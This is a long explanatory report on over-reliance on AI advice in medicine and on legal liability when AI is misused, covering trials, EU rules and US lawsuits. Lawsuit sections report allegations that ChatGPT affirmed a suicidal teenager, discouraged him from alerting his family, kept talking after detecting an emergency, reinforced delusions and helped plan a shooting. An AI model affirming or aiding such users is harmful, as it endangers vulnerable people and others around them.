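Sources seem to work better than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources encouraged people to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance if they are easy to understand. Both findings fit the idea that people check when checking takes little effort. A lawyer can check a claim in a minute by following a link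 to the exact paragraph of a court decision, whereas a page of fluent argument takes longer to read and may persuade the lawyer without a check. Sources don't always prevent over-reliance, though, since the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment often thought that irrelevant passages supported a wrong answer.

The format of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats across 2,020 assessments by radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2% compared with working without AI, and by 7.2% compared with seeing the AI's output without an explanation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that a list of possible diagnoses, though more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Perhaps this is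 because a list doesn't include reasoning that a radiologist could check for errors. Step-by-step reasoning is one of the few remedies here that helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants tried to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did.

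Cognitive forcing designs had two drawbacks. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Such people already used the chatbot less in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, so cognitive forcing may be least effective for the people most prone to over-reliance.

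Answering first may also make people stick to their own mistakes. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The software analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who answered before seeing the software's analysis scored 82% on average, and those who saw it first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect the patient, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

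The advice in this trial was usually good, so the doctors had few bad suggestions to guard against by answering first. With worse software, answering first might have been the better order. The doctors' answers also seem to have influenced the software. In a sample of cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the software's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the software went first. A developer could avoid this by having the software finish its own analysis before it receives the doctor's.

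Compliance is another weakness. Six of the 43 doctors who were meant to answer first didn't always follow the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answer. They were volunteers in a study, and doctors on a busy ward would have more reason to skip the step.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct doctors' attention to doubtful cases. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups, and each physician judged six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for each case.

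According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light's color depends on confidence ratings for the advice from three models, each made by a different company. The light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%.

Doctors with the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. All participants were required to have at least ten hours of AI training, so the light helped beyond what training had done. If it didn't change scores on the three sound cases, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. But the average would be the same if scores rose by 20 points on the flawed cases and fell by 5 on the sound ones. The combined score therefore doesn't show whether the light also made doctors reject good advice.

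The light may also work less well on natural errors, which are those a leading model made by itself. A model that reviews advice with a planted mistake has a good chance of detecting that something doesn't fit, but similar models may be prone to the same natural errors. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, had also written the advice. If all three models agreed on a wrong diagnosis, the light would turn green and might make the doctor more confident in it.

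### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

Most of these remedies aim to make people resist the software more. That helps only if they can tell when to resist. Suppose a person reviews every output and can change it. The accuracy of the final answers is

accuracy after review = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

where a is the AI's accuracy alone, o is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns, and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects half of them gains 50 right answers, but loses 90 by overturning a tenth of the 900 that were already right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

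Review therefore raises accuracy only if

c / o > a / (1 − a)

When an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if the share of errors they correct is more than nine times the share of right answers they overturn. The table shows the results for the same reviewer with more and less accurate software.

| AI's accuracy alone | How many times larger c must be than o | Accuracy after review (c = 50%, o = 10%) |
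|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78% |
| 80% | 4 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 86% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6% |

This reviewer helps when the software is right less than about 83% of the time, and does harm above that. An error counts towards c only if the reviewer replaces it with the right answer. A doctor who rejects the software's wrong diagnosis but substitutes another wrong one doesn't add to c.

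Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the doctors in their dermatology experiment did worse with the software's help than the software would have done alone. The software was wrong on two of the 16 questions, so it would have scored 87.5%, while the doctors using it scored 82.6%. They ended up with the right answer in about 34% of the cases where the software was wrong, and with a wrong answer in about 10% of those where it was right. The first share was about three times the second, but it had to be more than seven times the second for the doctors' review to improve accuracy, because the software was right on seven times as many questions as it got wrong.

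A warning signal that picks out likely errors can make the same reviewer useful again. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the signal flags 200 cases that contain 60 of its 100 errors. The reviewer checks only those 200, corrects 30 errors and overturns 14 of the 140 right answers. Accuracy rises to 91.6%, compared with 86% when the reviewer checked everything. The other 40 errors get no human check, which may be hard to defend to the affected patients.

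### Doctors and software that does better alone

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so access to it barely improved the doctors' scores even though its answers were better than theirs.

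Doctors in Goh and colleagues' study may have missed the model's benefit because they didn't know how to prompt it. Everett and colleagues reused the same cases and scoring with software that structured the exchange, and doctors who used it scored 7 to 10 points higher than those with conventional resources. The software alone had the highest average score, 87%, though its lead over the doctors who used it could be due to chance. Among doctors who answered before seeing the software's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Better design recovered much of the benefit missed in the earlier study, but the trial found no sign that doctors using the software were more accurate than the software alone.

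That agrees with a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that it is now better than people more often.

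In October 2026, Microsoft reported an even wider gap between doctors and software in a *Science* paper, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described an earlier version of the test, which uses 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or software starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model with the full case file supplies only the findings requested, and another judges whether the final diagnosis would lead to essentially the same treatment as the correct one. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses one language model to play five roles, including one that argues against the leading diagnosis and one that vetoes expensive tests of little value.

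MAI-DxO solved 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the software scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to limit costs still scored 81% on the hard cases, so the software's lead didn't come simply from ordering every test.

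With a gap this wide, even ideal teamwork would add little. If the doctor's and the software's mistakes on the hard cases were independent, both would be wrong in 0.17 × 0.64, or about 11%, of them. A doctor who could always tell which of the two diagnoses was right would therefore reach 89%, six points more than the software alone. Real mistakes probably overlap more than that, because a case that one gets wrong is likely to be hard for the other, so the possible gain is smaller. A doctor who had no way to tell which diagnosis was right would do best to accept the software's.

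### Tests and real patients

This conclusion holds only if the test resembles clinical practice. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors in Microsoft's study were not a team of specialists, which a hospital would normally use for such cases. Access to references alone raised their score by 14 points, so colleagues might have raised it further. The test cases also all involved patients ill enough for their cases to be published, so they can't show how often the software would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a serious disease.

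The 2025 version of the benchmark also contains invented findings, because the language model with the case file made up a plausible result when someone ordered a test that the original patient never had. That model had access to the diagnosis, so its replies might have revealed it. Physicians reviewed 508 of the replies and found eight that were potentially problematic but none that revealed the diagnosis, so leaks probably explain little of the gap.

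Other recent results are less one-sided. An OpenAI model given emergency patients' details and medical history was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked without images, sounds or nonverbal cues, according to TechSpot. David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told TechSpot that the model might be ready for use, but that the open question was how to introduce it into clinical workflows in ways that improve care.

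AI models may be weak at early diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a study of 21 models from 2025. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider along the way. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* argues that real triage, where information is incomplete and disorganised, is the proper test for software that deals directly with patients, and that clinicians are still better at it.

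Microsoft's next study should provide better evidence. It will test MAI-DxO on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital (KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with the software while physicians evaluate them independently. Because neither can influence the other, the hospital can learn how often each is right and how much their mistakes overlap. Each hospital would still need to check the result on its own patients, as Epic's sepsis model showed.

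Having information the software lacks is a good reason to overrule it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A doctor who notices that a patient looks much worse than the notes suggest is in a similar position. Reaching a different conclusion from the same notes is a weaker reason, especially if the software has a better record on such cases.

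Rare errors can also justify a reviewer who lowers accuracy, if those errors are much more harmful than the mistakes the reviewer adds. Suppose that each error by the AI means a missed cancer, and each wrongly overturned answer only an unnecessary scan. With harms L for an AI error and M for a reviewer's mistake, review reduces total harm if

c / o > (a / (1 − a)) × (M / L)

If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the required ratio for software that is right 90% of the time falls from nine to 0.9. The reviewer who cut accuracy to 86% then reduces the total harm by about 41%. But a reviewer who wrongly clears a patient the software had flagged may cause a cancer to be missed. Screening programmes can prevent this by letting the reviewer add patients for further tests but not remove them.

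### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

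Very little evidence suggests that knowing about automation bias protects people from it. A reviewer who can reverse the software's outputs can also reverse correct ones. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch or limit how many correct outputs they may reverse. A hospital could therefore give a trained doctor full authority over accurate software, apparently satisfy each item on the article's list, and get worse results than the software would produce alone.

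"Effectively" could mean something stricter. A provider could measure both rates by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary work. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In medicine, the software would have to reveal the test case before anyone acted on it, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Still, a hospital could use the results to decide whether the doctor should review every case, only the doubtful ones, or only those where a mistake would be especially dangerous. It could also see whether reviewers were losing the skill to check.

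Being able to switch off a system is valuable even where reviewing each case isn't. If an update makes the software misread every scan from one type of machine, someone has to notice the pattern and switch the software off. Noticing it requires monitoring results across many patients, which is hard for a doctor who sees one output at a time.

Article 14 is more specific about software that identifies people from a distance, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and correctly confirm 90% of true ones. If they judge independently, they will both confirm only 4% of false matches, but also only 81% of true ones. Missing more true matches is worthwhile when a false match can put an innocent person in jail. But the calculation assumes the two judgments are independent,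 and two officers who compare the same blurred picture with the same lookalike will tend to make the same mistake. An officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may also hardly look. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

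## Who answers in law when software is misused

Safety rules such as Article 14 require organisations to take precautions. Liability law determines who pays if someone is hurt, so a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. Prosecutors can already charge someone who uses AI to commit a crime, and courts have fined lawyers for filing invented citations. The law is much less settled on when the developer must also pay.

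### Foreseeable misuse and the user's own fault

In most US states, the maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures, even if the maker was careful. Lawyers call this strict liability. A design can be defective because the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. A maker may also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. Negligence is a separate claim, in which the injured person must show that the maker didn't take reasonable care.

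A customer's misuse doesn't automatically defeat these claims, because a maker has to allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though it was sold for sitting. The maker would have a much better defence against someone who used the chair to prop up a car. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

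The user's own carelessness can still reduce the award. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after his car door opened in a crash and he fell out. The company argued that he had been drinking and had neither locked the door nor worn his harness. The California Supreme Court ruled that a jury could reduce the compensation by the driver's share of the fault, even under strict liability. Suppose a jury puts a family's losses at $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the user. The family would receive $4 million in California but generally nothing in Florida, which since 2023 has barred claims by people more than half responsible for their own injury.

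### Product, service or speech

Strict liability applies only to products. If a court decides a chatbot is a service, the injured person normally has to prove negligence. If the court decides the chatbot's answers are protected speech, the First Amendment may bar the claim. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people post. That defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, since the company's own model writes the answers.

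The leading ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional personalities. The company argued that its app was a service and that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

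Conway distinguished the app from the ideas it conveys. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes two earlier cases that show the difference. One court refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a defective product, because the alleged harm came from the game's violent ideas. Another treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product, because the claim concerned a defect in the app. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

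The ruling carries limited weight. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would justify a claim. Other courts don't have to follow Conway, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the decision. Courts have also disagreed about social media. In 2023 a California judge found Facebook closer to a service than a product, while a federal judge examined each feature of several platforms separately.

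Conway's distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A tendency to agree with a despairing user is also part of the design, but it exists only in the chatbot's words. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore increasingly target safeguards, default settings, marketing and the lack of a way to bring in a human, as K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains.

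Showing that a safer design was feasible may also be difficult. National Law Review points out that nobody programs a model's individual answers, and quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. This seems a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because a family doesn't have to explain why the model wrote a particular sentence if it can show that a classifier would have stopped the conversation. Developers already use classifiers that can cut off an answer partway.

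Companies have had little success in blaming their chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for giving wrong advice about fares. A German court has since rejected a company's argument that its chatbot was a third party and ordered the company to stop the false claims, though it allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court (DLA Piper, 2026). Both cases were against deployers, the companies that offered the chatbots to customers. In California, a law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the user was at fault.

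### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They set out their case more fully in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. No court has yet tested their allegations.

According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for schoolwork and within months was confiding in it about his distress. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide, discouraged him from letting his family see signs of what he intended, and continued the conversation after detecting an emergency. They blame its design, citing a memory that stored personal details, a human-like manner, and a tendency to affirm whatever he said and to prolong conversations.

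The family's best argument is that OpenAI had a safer design and abandoned it. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with instructions to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation, while telling the model not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden content and told the model to take extra care instead. The family says Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

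That argument is strong on feasibility, because OpenAI could hardly say that refusing was impossible, but weaker on whether refusing was safer. A flat refusal can endanger someone in distress, and OpenAI could defend the change as an attempt to avoid that harm. The family would then need to show that the new instructions were a poor way to avoid it, for example because they had the model continue without a reliable point at which to stop.

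OpenAI said in its answer, filed in November 2025, that Adam's death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). The company pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and included an instruction not to rely on the output as the only source of truth.

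"Unforeseeable" is the hardest of these words to defend. A company that forbids a use in its terms has evidently thought of it. If the family is right about the instructions, OpenAI had also told the model how to respond when users talked about suicide. Use by teenagers was equally predictable. A Pew survey found that the share of US teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork had doubled in a year, according to a plaintiffs' filing attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it didn't foresee such long and intense use by one person. But the test in product liability law is usually whether a maker could foresee the general kind of misuse, not its exact course.

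OpenAI has a better argument that Adam was at fault for breaching its terms and that this should reduce the award. But courts compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. A jury may also be reluctant to blame a suicidal teenager for talking about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and objected that the company was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work (PC Gamer). The clause about sources of truth is better suited to a case about false information, which isn't the family's main complaint.

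OpenAI's strongest argument is that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death. It says that he reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot (Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). It also says that ChatGPT repeatedly refused his requests and told him more than 100 times to contact people he trusted or a crisis service, according to the think tank AEI. If he was already at high risk and the software kept directing him toward help, a jury might conclude that a different design would have made no difference. But California law doesn't require a defect to be the only cause of an injury, so the family could still win by showing that the design was a substantial factor in making an existing risk worse.

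By the family's count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). The 1,275 mentions probably include many of the refusals and referrals, so they don't show how often the chatbot encouraged him. The number of referrals doesn't show what the chatbot wrote in between, either. The flags are more useful evidence because they suggest that OpenAI's software detected the danger but did not end the conversations or alert anyone. A jury would have to read the conversations, and OpenAI has filed the full transcripts under seal.

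### Where the US cases stand

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence as of early December 2026. The decisions so far mostly concern which court should hear a case and whether it should proceed alongside others.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated California cases, including *Raine* | ChatGPT's design contributed to suicides, delusions and other psychological harm | One court in San Francisco will handle them together |
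| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court in California | ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | The case can proceed alongside the state cases |
| *Joshi v. OpenAI*, federal court in Florida | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting | No ruling found on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case |
| Florida's suit | OpenAI deceived the public about safety and created a public nuisance | The case belongs in state court |
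| Suits by eight other states | OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety | No ruling found |

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination of twelve California cases against OpenAI (JCCP 5431) and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the plan, but the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The Judicial Council then ordered the coordination, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The plaintiffs who asked for it expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, and a single judge can decide for all of them whether ChatGPT is a product. The user's fault is harder to decide jointly, because a 16-year-old and an adult subscriber may bear different shares of it. Lawyers filed more suits in October and expect them to join the group.

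In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Both estates allege that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that people around him were spying on him and trying to kill him. His mother's estate sued in state court and his own estate in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case there, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

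One of Seeborg's reasons matters for foreseeability. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about, and the risk that a user will harm himself may differ from the risk that he will harm someone else (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The misuse defence could also affect the two estates differently. Soelberg's estate has to answer for his own conduct as a user. His mother's claim doesn't rest on any use of her own, so OpenAI can blame her son but can't easily argue that she misused the software.

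Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, helped him plan the attack, and had no adequate way to refer a dangerous conversation to a human. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that someone may be liable for handing a dangerous object to a person unfit to use it. She argues that OpenAI did this by leaving the gunman's account open. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has filed a separate suit (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

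OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

OpenAI's argument is stronger against Joshi's claim that it should have alerted the police than against the claim that its design was defective. Any developer can foresee that somebody will use a chatbot to plan violence, and that may be enough for a design claim. A duty to alert the police requires knowledge about a particular person. US law doesn't generally require anyone to protect strangers from a third party's crime unless they have a special relationship with the perpetrator or the victim. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California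 Supreme Court found such a relationship between a therapist and a patient who had threatened an identifiable woman. A Florida court would have to decide whether a company is in a comparable position when a user chats with its software for months and nobody on its staff reads the conversations.

A broad duty to report users would also produce many false alarms. If monitoring software wrongly identified just one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as planning violence, OpenAI would report 8,000 innocent people to the police in a week. A duty that applied only after a trained employee had reviewed the conversation would be easier to justify, but it could discourage companies from reviewing conversations at all.

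Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, and they also object to its collection of children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

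The misuse defence may help OpenAI less against a deception claim, which depends largely on what the company told the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements that show ChatGPT running a farm, fixing cars and helping people manage their healthcare, but don't mention that it makes mistakes. It also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A company that encourages reliance in its advertising will find it harder to call that reliance misuse, although general boasts don't always amount to deception.

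Product liability law offers less to people who lose only money by relying on a wrong answer than to people who are injured. In July 2026 the owner of a bridal design business sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drafted faulty confidentiality agreements for her. She says she reasonably expected accurate answers from a paid service sold as an assistant (Daily Journal). US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law and claims for deception, so the terms of use matter much more than in an injury case. The Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice delayed his treatment doesn't face that obstacle, because he has a physical injury.

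### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled by legislation some questions that US courts are still considering. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the company's servers. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update can count as a new product. In the United States, a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would also apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

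Under the directive, courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it is defective. According to the explanatory text, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behaviour of children, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker can't exclude its liability by contract, but a court may reduce or reject a claim if the injured person was also at fault.

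Under the directive, a family like the Raines would therefore not have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a product, and a ban in the terms of use would give OpenAI little protection by itself. OpenAI could still argue that the design wasn't defective, that it didn't cause the death, or that the user was partly at fault. In a case like Joshi's, the claimant would still have to establish a defect in the software, but if that defect had also caused the harm, the gunman's crime would not reduce the company's liability to the victim.

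The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume what the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This could help a family that can't inspect the model their child talked to.

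The directive has two large gaps for AI misuse. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. The bridal designer would therefore need another kind of claim in Europe as well. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes such a model and a company builds it into a commercial product, an injured customer can claim against the company but not the hobbyist.

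### When changing the purpose makes a deployer the provider

The EU AI Act assigns safety duties before anyone is hurt, and a change of purpose can move those duties from one company to another. Suppose an employer buys a general chatbot to summarise documents and later uses it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is one of the fields in which the Act classes AI systems as high-risk. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose legally becomes its provider. The employer would then have to manage the system's risks, prepare its technical documentation and have its compliance assessed, as if it had developed the system.

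The original developer stops being the provider of that system but must still give the employer information and technical help. It has no such duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its software into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a statement would have to document a model that another company had trained, without that company's help, which would in effect bar many employers from using the software this way.

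The outcome is different if the developer advertised its chatbot for every kind of office work. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the chatbot's intended purpose could then already include ranking applicants, so the employer would not have changed that purpose and the developer would remain the provider. The wording of the sales material therefore matters to both companies, and a developer that wants to avoid these duties has to advertise its product less broadly.

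The change-of-purpose rule doesn't cover every out-of-scope use. If a hospital uses software that is already high-risk, without modifying it, to treat patients whom the instructions exclude, the hospital might not become the provider. It would breach a separate duty to follow the instructions.

These duties apply from December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive fields and from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company that breaches them can be fined, but the fines don't compensate the people harmed. A breach can also help someone who sues under the Product Liability Directive. If a company violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
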